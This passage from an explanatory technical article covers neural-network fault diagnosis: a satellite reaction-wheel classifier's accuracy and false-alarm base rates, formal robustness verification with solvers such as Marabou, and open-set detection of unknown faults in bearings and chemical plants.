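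Each of the four faults has three urgency levels, with level 3 the most likely to lead to an early breakdown, so the classifier has twelve fault labels and one for a healthy wheel. It first applies thresholds to the average friction to detect fault B and the most urgent level of fault A. A neural network then checks the C histogram, and if it finds no fault C, a second network checks the D histogram. Further thresholds sort the remaining recordings into healthy, A1 and A2.

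Each network has one hidden layer of ten neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU).

The classifier gives each recording only one of the thirteen labels, although Penacho Riveiros and colleagues allow a wheel to have any number of the faults at once. If a wheel had both B1, a mild fault, and C3, an urgent one, the thresholds would label the recording B1 and the C network would never process its histogram. The ground station would then be notified only of B1.

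### The scores, and what they mean when faults are rare

The labelled data consisted of 2,000 recordings of healthy wheels and 3,221 of faulty ones (683 with fault A, 871 with B, 792 with C and 875 with D). Longuet and colleagues trained the diagnoser on 40 per cent of the data and measured its accuracy on a validation set. They describe the data only as proprietary. The companion paper used recordings from a detailed simulator built by Thales Alenia Space, so its results do not show how the method performs on wheels in orbit.

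A confusion matrix compares the true condition with the diagnoser's output. The one for this diagnoser contains the following percentages.

| True condition | Correct label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 98.1 | A1 0.9, D1 0.6, D2 0.2, D3 0.2 |
| A1 | 92.1 | healthy 6.7, A2 1.1 |
| A2 | 95.6 | A1 3.1, D1 1.3 |
| A3 | 99.4 | A2 0.6 |
| B1 | 99.4 | healthy 0.6 |
| B2 | 99.4 | B1 0.6 |
| B3, C1, C3 | 100 | none |
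| C2 | 98 | C3 2 |
| D1 | 95.6 | D2 4.4 |
| D2 | 79.7 | D3 19.2, D1 1.1 |
| D3 | 85.6 | D2 14.4 |

Overall sensitivity was 99.6 per cent, counting a fault as found even if the diagnoser named the wrong kind or urgency. Nearly all the missed faults were mild cases of A. Sensitivity for D was 100 per cent, although the diagnoser gave about a fifth of the D2 recordings the wrong urgency.

The overall positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were real, was 97.1 per cent. Unlike sensitivity, this figure depends on how common faults are in the data. The matrix shows false alarms on 1.9 per cent of healthy recordings, and the two figures together imply that about 39 per cent of the recordings were faulty. In the class counts above, 62 per cent were faulty, which would give a positive predictive value of 98.8 per cent, so the validation set probably had a different mix. Both shares are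 far higher than they would be on a working satellite.

Suppose instead that one recording in a thousand comes from a faulty wheel. Among 100,000 recordings, 100 are then faulty, and the diagnoser reports 99.6 of them on average. It also raises false alarms on 1.9 per cent of the 99,900 healthy recordings, which is about 1,898. Of roughly 1,998 alarms, only 5 per cent are real. In general, if a share q of recordings is faulty,

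positive predictive value = 0.996q / [0.996q + 0.019(1 − q)].

| Share of recordings with a fault | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 39 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Even a diagnoser that caught every fault would leave the share of alarms that are real at about 5 per cent. For 97.1 per cent of alarms to be real when one recording in a thousand contains a fault, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1.9 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, showing a rate that low at 95 per cent confidence takes about 100,000 independent healthy recordings without a false alarm. A satellite that checked each of its four wheels every six hours would need 17 years to produce that many.

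The same satellite would raise about two false alarms a week at the present rate. Ground staff might tolerate this if most were of low urgency, and the matrix shows that only 0.2 per cent of healthy recordings produce a false alarm at level 3. They could also wait for a second alarm in a row, which would raise the share of alarms that were real from 5 to 73 per cent, but only if errors on consecutive recordings were independent.

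### How a solver proves a property

A classifier is locally robust at a given input if it assigns the same label to every input within a stated distance of it. A draft aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, calls this property stability. In the reaction-wheel study, the distance is how much a chosen disturbance, such as sensor noise of a certain strength, changes the input.

Longuet and colleagues used Marabou, a program that checks properties of neural networks. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that such programs search for a counterexample, an allowed input that produces a forbidden output. If a complete search finds none, the property holds. In the common input format, engineers have to write the negated property themselves, and a mistake in it can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

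The two-neuron vibration network from earlier is small enough to check by hand. It computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1) from a vibration strength x, and reports a worn bearing if its output, h₁ − 3h₂ − 0.5, is positive. Suppose the network correctly reports wear at x = 1.1, and engineers want to prove that it also reports wear for every x from 0.9 to 1.3. The solver negates that claim and searches for an x in the range that gives an output of zero or less.

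Each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum. Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes a single linear formula.

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible x | Output | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | none, since x would be 0 or less | −0.5 | none |
| off | on | none, since x cannot be both below 0 and above 1 | 2.5 − 3x | none |
| on | off | 0.9 to 1 | x − 0.5 | none |
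| on | on | 1 to 1.3 | 2.5 − 2x | 1.25 to 1.3 |

The last row contains a counterexample, x = 1.3, where the output is −0.1 and the network reports a healthy bearing. If the engineers shrink the range to 1.0–1.2, a counterexample would have to be at least 1.25 and at most 1.2, which is impossible, so the property holds for every value in the range. In a network with many inputs, each pattern of on and off neurons gives a set of linear inequalities, which standard algorithms can solve quickly.

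Ten neurons have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such patterns, so a computer can check them all. For 300 neurons the maximum is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

Solvers therefore try to rule out many patterns at once, often by calculating rough limits on each neuron's output. For x from 1.0 to 1.2, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the output is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1. This doesn't prove the property, because no single x produces both the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂. But if the solver cuts the range at 1.1 and 1.15, the same calculation gives lower limits of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 for the three pieces. All are positive, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound.

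Approximate verification is faster than exact verification but can leave some cases undecided. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared an exact method with an approximate one on a safety property of 45 collision-avoidance networks. The exact method settled all 45 in 1,371 seconds, while the approximate method took 52 seconds and left 16 undecided.

### Why large networks are hard, and what current solvers manage

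Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here by running the network on the proposed counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it.

Logic puzzles show how such a translation works. Let a and b each be 0 or 1. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a − b) outputs 0 if at least one of them is 1, and otherwise outputs 1, so it tests the condition "a or b". A network can add up the outputs of thousands of these neurons, one for each condition in the puzzle, with a few extra neurons to ensure that every input is 0 or 1. The total is 0 only if the inputs meet all the conditions, so finding an input with a total of 0 solves the puzzle.

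A solver that was fast on every network could therefore also quickly solve every logic puzzle of this kind, and many scheduling and routing problems. Nobody has found such a solver, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so a large network may still be easy to check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen current solvers, not including Marabou, on 3,373 problems in the main track, with time limits averaging a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

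The problems closest to fault diagnosis came from Collins Aerospace. They concern three networks, with up to 262,000 parameters, that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from recent sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. In some problems, the tool must check whether the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of a network's several hundred inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Because so few inputs change, these problems are easier than ones in which every sensor is noisy.

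A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The winner solved all 18 problems on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 on much smaller image classifiers. The organisers had chosen those 60 problems partly for their difficulty. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers, the tools found many counterexamples but proved no properties.

Solvers can also return wrong results. The organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote largely with an AI coding assistant, came second with no recorded errors. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so an error that all the tools share could go unnoticed.

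Rounding also casts doubt on a proof, because many solvers reason about exact real numbers, whereas a computer running the network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that numerical details can change the label of an input very close to a boundary. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar gap between the version of a network that a solver checks and the program that runs. A proof for a satellite's network should therefore leave some margin for rounding on the satellite's own processor.

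The reaction-wheel networks are tiny by these standards. Each query to Marabou had 13 constraints and 60 variables, and the solver could always reach a definite answer. Checking one recording took three queries, one for each wrong label the network could give.

### Six kinds of disturbance

After consulting domain experts, Longuet and colleagues chose six disturbances for the spin and friction readings. Three add Gaussian, uniform or Poisson noise. The other three are a slow drift like that of a degrading sensor, a change of scale, and the random loss of some readings.

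They measured the strength of most disturbances by the signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power), in decibels. The strongest noise and drift had a ratio of 35 decibels, or a typical error of about 1.8 per cent of the signal. The strongest change of scale had a ratio of 20 decibels, or a 10 per cent change. Beyond these limits, the classifier was never robust.

The study tested only recordings that the diagnoser had classified correctly. These included all such recordings of faults C and D, a sample of 300 without fault C, and another 300 with neither fault C nor fault D. For each one, Marabou either proved that the label stayed the same under the disturbance or found a counterexample.

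| Disturbance | Exact label, including urgency | Detecting whether the fault is present |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | more robust than with other noise | more robust than with other noise |
| Gaussian noise | less robust | risk of missed faults when strong |
| Poisson noise | least robust | missed faults possible in up to 100 per cent of cases when strong |
| Slow drift | little change | fairly stable |
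| Lost readings, 0.1 to 50 per cent | little change for most classes | fairly stable |
| Change of scale | strongly affected above 2 per cent | fairly robust, with missed faults likelier than false alarms |

The diagnosis method helps explain the last two rows. The histograms sort jumps by size, so a change of scale can move a jump into a neighbouring bin and alter the urgency level, even though the jump is still plainly visible. Losing half the readings at random leaves enough data on either side of a jump to measure it. The Poisson noise in the study averages 1 before scaling, while the other two kinds of noise average zero, so the Poisson noise shifts the readings as well as scattering them.

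In one example, the diagnoser correctly labelled a recording C1. The researchers added Gaussian noise of 0.5 per cent, and Marabou found a possible histogram that the network labelled C2. The diagnoser would still detect the fault, but the wrong label would matter if the satellite's operators responded differently to the two levels.

### The gap between the recording and the proof

A proof about the whole diagnoser would have to cover every histogram that a disturbed recording could produce. Longuet and colleagues could not calculate this set, because the processing was complex Python code that no formal tool they knew of could analyse. Instead, they disturbed each recording ten times, computed the ten histograms, and noted the smallest and largest value in each bin. Marabou then checked every histogram within those limits. Drift and changes of scale involve no randomness, so for these they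 used ten different strengths.

The researchers acknowledge that this box may leave out histograms that the disturbance can produce and include others that it cannot. If ten random copies set the limits for a single bin, an eleventh copy is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven, so it falls outside the limits with a probability of up to 2/11, or 18 per cent. The proof does not cover a histogram with even one value outside the limits. With 20 independent bins, the chance of this could be as high as 98 per cent.

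The real figure is probably much lower. The researchers found that using 100 copies instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2 per cent. If the bin values followed a bell curve, the expected increase in width would be about 63 per cent. The histograms may therefore take only a few distinct values, most of which appear within ten copies. This is good evidence that the box covers typical noise, but an average width is weak evidence about whether a rare histogram could fall far outside the box.

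The box also contains histograms that cannot occur. The bins of the D histogram hold relative frequencies, which add up to 1. If one copy gives (0.6, 0.4) for two bins and another gives (0.4, 0.6), the box includes (0.6, 0.6), which adds up to 1.2. A counterexample that Marabou finds there does not show a real weakness of the diagnoser. The measured robustness can thus be too low because the box includes impossible histograms, or too high because the box is too small in other places, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

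The proof also covers only what happens after the software has found the jumps and built the histograms. If noise hides the fall that follows a rise, the software finds no matching pair and counts the rise in the D histogram, so part of the evidence for fault C never reaches the C network. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues describe their method of assigning jumps to causes as "inherently fragile" when the software misses a jump or detects a false one, and they added a step that can reject doubtful jumps.

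Even a perfect box would not guarantee a stable diagnosis, because the software applies the thresholds before it runs the networks. A disturbance might raise the average friction enough for the software to label a C2 recording A3. The C network would then never receive the histogram, so proving that the network classifies it as C2 would not rule out this error. A full proof would need to cover the thresholds, the networks and the order in which they run. The thresholds are simple enough for existing solvers, so the main obstacle is the processing that comes before them.

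### Random noise and deliberate attack

Random noise rarely produces the worst combination of changes. A diagnoser might, for example, add up 100 sensor readings and change its answer if the total rises by 0.5. If each reading randomly goes up or down by 0.01, the total typically moves by about 0.1, and it rises by at least 0.5 about once in 3.5 million attempts. Someone who chose the changes could raise the total by 1 by adding 0.01 to every reading.

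An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, to cause a wrong answer. *DeepProv* (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know details of the network, from black-box attackers, who can usually only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Its experiments concern image classification and malware detection, where the data differ greatly from a wheel's friction readings.

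The solver competition provides some evidence on sensor data. One entrant, SobolBox, treats a network as a black box and combines systematic sampling with a search for extreme outputs. On a set of sentence-classification problems, it found 203 counterexamples, while the best tools, which use the network's weights, found 662. On the Collins Aerospace networks that estimate component life, however, SobolBox found all 17 known counterexamples, so knowing the weights gave no advantage there. The competition did not test classifiers that name faults.

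In the reaction-wheel study's noise tests, Marabou searches for the worst histogram in the box, but random disturbances determine the size of the box. An attacker who could alter the raw readings might smooth out the fall after each rise, so that the software found no matching pairs. Ten random copies would almost never contain such a pattern. The results therefore support claims about the tested noise, but not about deliberate tampering. They may not apply to a defective sensor either, if its errors follow a pattern other than the drift and scaling in the study.

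### Regions where the label is certain

Longuet and colleagues also looked for conditions that guarantee a label without referring to a particular recording. They set an upper limit for each bin and then used a weighted sum, which multiplies each bin's value by its position and adds the results. For example, a histogram with values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in its first three bins has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. A histogram with larger jumps has a higher sum.

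The researchers proved that the C network labels every histogram C1 if it stays within the C1 limits and has a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83. The proof for C3 required a sum between 2.56 and 4.29. The proof for "no C" required a sum between 0.51 and 1 and limits on the averages of three and four neighbouring bins. These conditions excluded 11 per cent of the study's correctly classified C1 histograms, 1.3 per cent of those without fault C, and none of those with C3.

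These proofs are stronger than the local results because they do not depend on ten sampled copies. A satellite could also use them in operation, since checking whether a new histogram lies in a proven region takes only a few additions and comparisons. If it does, the network's label is certain, but whether that label is correct still depends on the training data and the software that built the histogram.

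The researchers found no such conditions for C2 or for any level of fault D. This is unsurprising for D, since the diagnoser often confuses D2 with D3. But it labelled 98 per cent of C2 recordings correctly, so high accuracy on a validation set does not guarantee that engineers can find a simple region to prove.

### Faults without a label

A network can be locally robust and still wrong, because local robustness only concerns whether its answer changes when the input changes slightly. The vibration network gives a wrong answer at x = 2, which is 0.75 from the nearest boundary, so a solver could prove that the answer stays the same for any smaller change in x. Its correct answer at x = 1.1 is only a fifth as robust, since that point is 0.15 from the nearest boundary.

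The same can happen with a fault that is missing from the thirteen labels. The companion paper calculates friction from the wheel's acceleration and the motor current. If the current sensor starts to read 10 per cent high, the calculated friction at constant speed will also be 10 per cent too high, although the bearing has not changed. The diagnoser has no label for a defective sensor, so it may report fault A, fault B or a healthy wheel. A proof that small disturbances don't change its answer would show only that it makes the same mistake consistently.

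The proven regions also cannot serve as a test for unfamiliar faults. A histogram outside all of them might come from a new fault or from an ordinary case of C2. A new fault could produce a histogram inside one of the regions, where the network will always give it a familiar label. Rejecting unfamiliar faults requires a separate rule for when to answer "unknown".

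## Faults that were absent from the training data

Unlike the satellite's closed-set classifier, an open-set diagnoser can label a recording "unknown fault". This label is useful only if the diagnoser applies it to the recordings of faults that were absent from the training data.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways in which inputs can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the old labels still apply, for example when a worn bearing runs at a new speed. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to a class that had no training examples, such as a cracked gear. A good diagnoser should still report the worn bearing but reject the cracked gear as an unknown class. This is hard because both faults produce unfamiliar sensor readings.

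### High confidence in a wrong label

A typical classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores to percentages with the softmax function,

p_c = e^(o_c) / (e^(o_1) + e^(o_2) + … + e^(o_k)),

where o_c is the score for label c and k is the number of labels. Suppose a drone's diagnoser has the labels "healthy", "worn bearing" and "unbalanced propeller". A motor mount comes loose, a fault with no training examples, and the three scores are 1, 6 and 2. The exponentials are 2.7, 403.4 and 7.4, which add up to 413.5, so the diagnoser reports a worn bearing with 97.6 per cent confidence.

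The percentages for the known labels always add up to 100, which leaves nothing for any other explanation. They also depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −9, −4 and −8 give the same 97.6 per cent, even though every label now has a much lower score.

A network's confidence can rise as its input moves further from the training data. Suppose a two-label network gives "healthy" a score of 0 and "worn bearing" a score of 4(x − 1), where x is the strength of the vibration. Its confidence in a worn bearing is 50 per cent at x = 1 and 98.2 per cent at x = 2. If the training data stopped at x = 2 and a loose mount shakes the motor at x = 5, the network's confidence in a worn bearing is 99.99999 per cent.

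### Thresholds, distances and tails

The simplest open-set method is a confidence threshold: the diagnoser outputs "unknown" if its highest percentage is below a set value, such as 90. This works for inputs that fall between the known labels, such as one with scores of 3, 3.2 and 2.9, where the highest percentage is only 39. But the loose mount, at 97.6 per cent, would still get a known label. A variant applies the threshold to the highest raw score instead. This would separate a score of 6 from a score of −4, but it would miss the violent vibration, whose raw score is also very high.

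Distance methods avoid this problem by measuring how close an input is to the training data. Before computing scores, a network converts each recording into a list of numbers called features. Engineers average the features of each class to find its centre, and the diagnoser rejects any recording that is too far from the nearest centre. Many methods use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the class spreads in each direction. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one feature and 0.5 in another, uncorrelated feature, a difference of 2 counts as one unit in the first and four in the second. Distance methods can still miss new faults because training favours features that separate the known classes. The network may discard the detail that distinguishes a new fault, which then has features close to a known class's centre.

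Someone still has to decide how far is too far. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. They take the training recordings that the network classified correctly, measure their distances from the centre and keep only the largest. To this tail they fit a Weibull curve, a standard formula for extremes. For a new recording at distance d beyond the start of the tail, the curve gives

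q = 1 − exp[−((d − s)/w)^κ],

where s is where the tail starts, w is its width and κ sets its shape. With s = 2, w = 0.5 and κ = 2, a recording at distance 2.3 has q = 0.30, and one at distance 3 has q = 0.98. A diagnoser with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the nearer recording and reject the other.

Li and Atoui's team call q a rejection probability. It is the share of the fitted tail that lies closer to the centre than the new recording, not the probability that the fault is unknown. If the tail holds the farthest 5 per cent of known recordings and the curve fits, a threshold of 0.95 should reject about 0.25 per cent of all known recordings. Engineers can therefore set the rate of false rejections without any examples of unknown faults, but the curve does not show how many unknown faults the diagnoser will miss, because that depends on how far from the centre the recordings of those faults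 lie.

### A rule with two tests

Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, combine two distance tests in a diagnoser for bearings. Their network filters the vibration signal with adjustable wavelets (short wave-like pulses), links each recording to its ten nearest neighbours and blends their features. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest class centre, d₂ the distance to the second nearest, and σ a learned measure of the nearest class's spread, which plays the part of a standard deviation. The diagnoser answers "unknown" if

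d₁/d₂ > 0.3 or d₁ > 3σ.

A recording with d₁ = 0.9, d₂ = 4.0 and σ = 0.2 has a ratio d₁/d₂ of 0.225, so the ratio test accepts it as a known fault. The distance test rejects it because d₁ is greater than 3σ, which is 0.6. The recording is much closer to one class than to any other, but too far away to belong to it. With the same σ, a recording with d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 1.0 passes the distance test but fails the ratio test, because it is not clearly closer to one class than to another (its ratio is 0.5).

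A limit of three standard deviations (3σ) excludes about 0.3 per cent of values when a single number follows a bell curve, but the distance test combines many features, so it may reject a different share of known recordings. The part of the training formula that fits σ to the data would, on its own, make σ about 1.4 times the typical (root-mean-square) distance of a class's recordings from its centre. The limit would then be about 4.2 times that distance, and only measurement can show how many known recordings lie beyond it.

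Zhu and colleagues tested the diagnoser on two public collections of bearing recordings. In the collection from Case Western Reserve University, experimenters had used electrical discharges to cut damage 0.007, 0.014 or 0.021 inches across into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. These nine kinds of damage and the healthy bearings make ten classes. The researchers trained the diagnoser on some of the classes at one motor speed, then tested it on those and others at a different speed. Each segment of recording lasted less than a tenth of a second.

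They report an H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes (a) and on unknown faults (u), or 2au/(a + u). The held-out faults in their task lists were of quite different kinds.

| Held-out faults | H-scores, per cent |
|---|---|
| Damage to a part with no damaged examples in training | 94.8, 96.1, 95.6 |
| Only new sizes of damage to familiar parts | 95.7, 95.2, 95.2 |
| Some of each | 98.5, 94.6 |

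For one task in the middle row, the network was trained on inner-ring damage of 0.007 and 0.021 inches and had to reject damage of 0.014 inches as unknown. A mechanic would surely prefer the answer "inner ring". Damage in a working bearing also grows gradually, so a diagnoser this strict might switch between a known fault and "unknown" as the damage grew through sizes inside and outside the training data.

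The second collection, from Paderborn University, is harder. The network trained on healthy bearings, inner-ring faults and outer-ring faults, and the unknown class consisted of combined faults. H-scores ranged from 79.7 to 98.8 per cent. The lowest score was on the task where only the load on the bearing changed, from 400 to 1,000 newtons, although the best of six rival methods scored 65.1 per cent on the same task.

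An H-score does not show which kind of error occurred. A score of 79.7 per cent could mean that both accuracies were at that level, or that the diagnoser labelled every known recording correctly but rejected only 66 per cent of the unknown ones, or the reverse. These results are very different for a safety case, but the study does not report the two accuracies separately.

### Plants that run in several modes

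Li and Atoui's team do report the two kinds of error separately. They studied industrial plants that switch between operating modes, such as different production rates. The same fault can then produce two separate clusters of features, which is a problem for any method that uses one centre per class. If one cluster lies around 0 and the other around 10, their shared centre is at 5, where there are no recordings, so a new fault at 5 would look like a perfect example of the old one.

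Their solution splits each class into one cluster per mode and fits a separate Weibull tail to each cluster. They tested it mainly on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They trained the network on the healthy state and twelve faults, in two of the plant's six modes at a time. Each test added one of three held-out faults: the sudden loss of a raw material, random variation in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, or a fault that the simulator's list describes only as "unknown".

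Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.0 per cent on known and unknown recordings combined, across 18 combinations of modes and held-out faults. The diagnoser accepted 1.28 per cent of unknown-fault recordings as known and rejected 1.12 per cent of known ones. With a single cluster per class, accuracy averaged 89.9 per cent and fell as low as 56.5 per cent. The six existing methods compared rejected few known recordings, but each accepted more than half of the unknown ones on average.

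The researchers also tested the design on a simulated chemical reactor, where accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent, and on a real heating and cooling rig at Wuhan University of Technology. The rig had only three conditions: healthy, a blocked pump and a blocked pipe. When each blockage was held out of training in turn, accuracy averaged 99.7 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for a confidence threshold. An existing method called ViM reached 99.5 per cent, so the new design had little advantage over the best alternative on this rig.

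These results are good, but the test data came from the same modes as the training data. If the plant entered a new mode, the diagnoser might repeatedly report an "unknown fault" when nothing was wrong. Neither this study nor the bearing study tested a vehicle or an aircraft.

### How much a held-out fault can prove

To test a network on an unfamiliar fault, the experimenter picks a known fault from a list and leaves it out of the training data. The Tennessee Eastman results, averaged over the six pairs of modes, show how much this choice matters. OpenMax, in the table, is an earlier method that also uses extreme values.

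| Held-out fault | Confidence threshold | OpenMax | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a raw material | 93.8 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| Varying cooling-water temperature | 83.0 | 69.2 | 98.3 |
| The simulator's "unknown" fault | 71.8 | 57.4 | 97.8 |

OpenMax would have looked sound if the researchers had held out only the loss of a raw material. The new method's accuracy hardly varies between faults, which is encouraging, but the result comes from only three faults. Thousands of recordings of one fault are repeated measurements of that fault and provide little evidence about others. By the zero-failure formula from earlier, a diagnoser that caught three randomly chosen kinds of fault would support only the claim that it misses fewer than 63 per cent of kinds. Even that claim would require choosing the three at random from the faults that will occur in service, and nobody has a list of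 those.

Faults recorded on the same rig also share its sensors, mounting and background noise. All the damage in the Case Western collection was made by the same cutting process, and a natural fatigue crack may produce a different vibration. The motor speeds in that collection vary by less than 4 per cent, from 1,730 to 1,797 revolutions per minute, so the tests provide little evidence about larger changes in speed.

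Researchers can also tune a threshold with the "unknown" faults in view. Zhu and colleagues chose the ratio of 0.3 by comparing H-scores on three of the Paderborn tasks, which contained the combined faults that the diagnoser was supposed never to have encountered. They found that ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 rejected too many known recordings, while ratios above 0.4 let too many unknown faults through. An engineer with a new machine has no examples of unknown faults for this comparison. Li and colleagues describe their rejection threshold only as "predefined". It would be better to set the threshold with one group of held-out faults and report results on another, ideally from a different machine.

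As with the satellite, the share of "unknown" answers that are correct depends on how rare unknown faults are. If one recording in a thousand contained an unknown fault, a diagnoser with the error rates from the Tennessee Eastman tests would be right in only 8 per cent of its "unknown" answers.

### When rejection can be learned

Machine-learning researchers call inputs from outside the training distribution out-of-distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether an algorithm can learn to detect such inputs when its training data contain only known classes. They count detection as learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of known and unknown data in a stated collection.

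If the collection includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable, because healthy and faulty readings can overlap. Suppose healthy vibration readings run up to 1.0 and a new fault produces readings from 0.8 to 1.5. The best answer for a reading of 0.9 depends on how often the new fault occurs and how often it produces such a reading. The training data contain no information about either.

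Even without overlap, a detector may accept an unknown fault, because the fault could lie in any of the gaps between training examples. If the detector rejects everything in those gaps, it may also reject most of the known recordings. Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition, but twelve 12-bit signals allow about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations even at a single instant. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

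Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can vary from case to case. Detection is still not always learnable when known and unknown inputs do not overlap. If a share α of the test inputs is unknown, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) across all such cases. With α = 0.1, this limit is 9 per cent, compared with an error rate of 10 per cent for a program that never answers "unknown".

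Stronger assumptions give better results.

| Assumption about known and unknown data | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| No overlap | no |
| A gap of at least a known size | yes |
| No overlap, and the density of either kind changes gradually, within known limits | yes |
| No overlap, and the known data fill a region without holes or dents | not with two or more signals |
| The same, and the known data are also spread smoothly rather than concentrated on an edge | yes, but no fixed number of examples is always enough |

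For the rows with a gap or a gradual density, engineers can also calculate a sufficient number of examples in advance if the known data stay within a range of known size.

If every unknown input is more than a distance g from all known ones, the detector can safely accept anything within g of a training example. For a signal whose known readings lie between 0 and 10, with g equal to 0.5, the range divides into 20 cells of width 0.5, and one training example covers its whole cell. After n examples, the share of known readings that fall in uncovered cells is at most 20/(2.718n) on average, so 736 examples keep the average rate of false rejections below 1 per cent. With twelve such signals there are 20¹² cells, and the same guarantee requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ examples. Real recordings usually occupy a tiny part of this space, so far fewer examples may be enough, but the guarantee then depends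 on knowing which part.

These theorems concern worst cases and do not show that a particular diagnoser will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work well because real data and common test sets have helpful properties, such as gaps, but it is doubtful that faults have these properties. Many faults grow from nothing, so no gap separates a healthy machine from a slightly damaged one. In the simulated reactor used by Li and colleagues, both held-out faults start with some quantity at its healthy value and slowly reduce it. A requirement for such a fault should therefore state how severe the fault must be before the diagnoser has to respond. The assumption of a convex region also fails whenever a fault forms separate clusters in different modes.

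### Faults that share a signature

Readings from different faults can overlap completely, as in the earlier example where two sensor faults together gave the same readings as one actuator fault. More training data or a larger network cannot separate such cases, and no open-set method can reject a new fault whose readings match those of a known one.

Diagnosability describes which faults the available measurements can separate. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) treats a set of failures as isolable if and only if the system's output distinguishes every pair in the set, which includes the healthy system. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) measures diagnosability by the largest number of simultaneous failures that the checks between components can always identify correctly. This number depends on the system, not on the diagnostic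 software. For example, comparing three altimeters identifies the faulty one if it alone reads 50 metres too high, but if two read 50 metres too high, the comparison wrongly identifies the healthy one as faulty.

Whether a fault can be identified may also depend on what the machine is doing. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) measures the average separation over time between the readings expected from the true fault and those expected from the closest alternative. If the separation is zero for a given series of commands, those commands cannot reveal which fault is present. For example, the reaction wheel's two kinds of friction fault can look alike at one spin rate but not at another, so a controller could change the speed to tell them apart.

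### Checking a design before building it

Engineers can find many of these ambiguities from a machine's equations, before they have any fault data. Structural analysis needs only a list of which quantities appear in each equation. According to *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020), a fault is structurally detectable if its equation belongs to a part of the model with more equations than unknowns. Engineers can use the extra equation to check the others. One fault is isolable from another if it remains detectable after the engineer removes the other fault's equation.

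*Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* applies the idea to a simulation of two connected water tanks. The model has eight equations, four for each tank, which describe its water balance, outlet, level sensor and flow sensor. The analysis yielded seven residuals, each using a different group of equations. A neural network then learned each residual's formula from fault-free data alone.

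| Where the fault is | Residuals that should react |
|---|---|
| Tank 1, water balance (for example a leak) | 5, 6, 7 |
| Tank 1, outlet | 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| Tank 1, level sensor | 2, 4, 6 |
| Tank 1, flow sensor | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Tank 2, water balance | 3, 4, 7 |
| Tank 2, outlet | 1, 3, 4, 7 |
| Tank 2, level sensor | 1, 4, 7 |
| Tank 2, flow sensor | 1, 3 |

A leak in tank 2 should trigger residuals 3, 4 and 7. A blocked outlet also affects all three, so the software can't rule it out unless it uses the fact that residual 1 did not trigger. The same applies to faults in tank 2's two sensors. The designer can see these ambiguities in the table and decide whether they matter.

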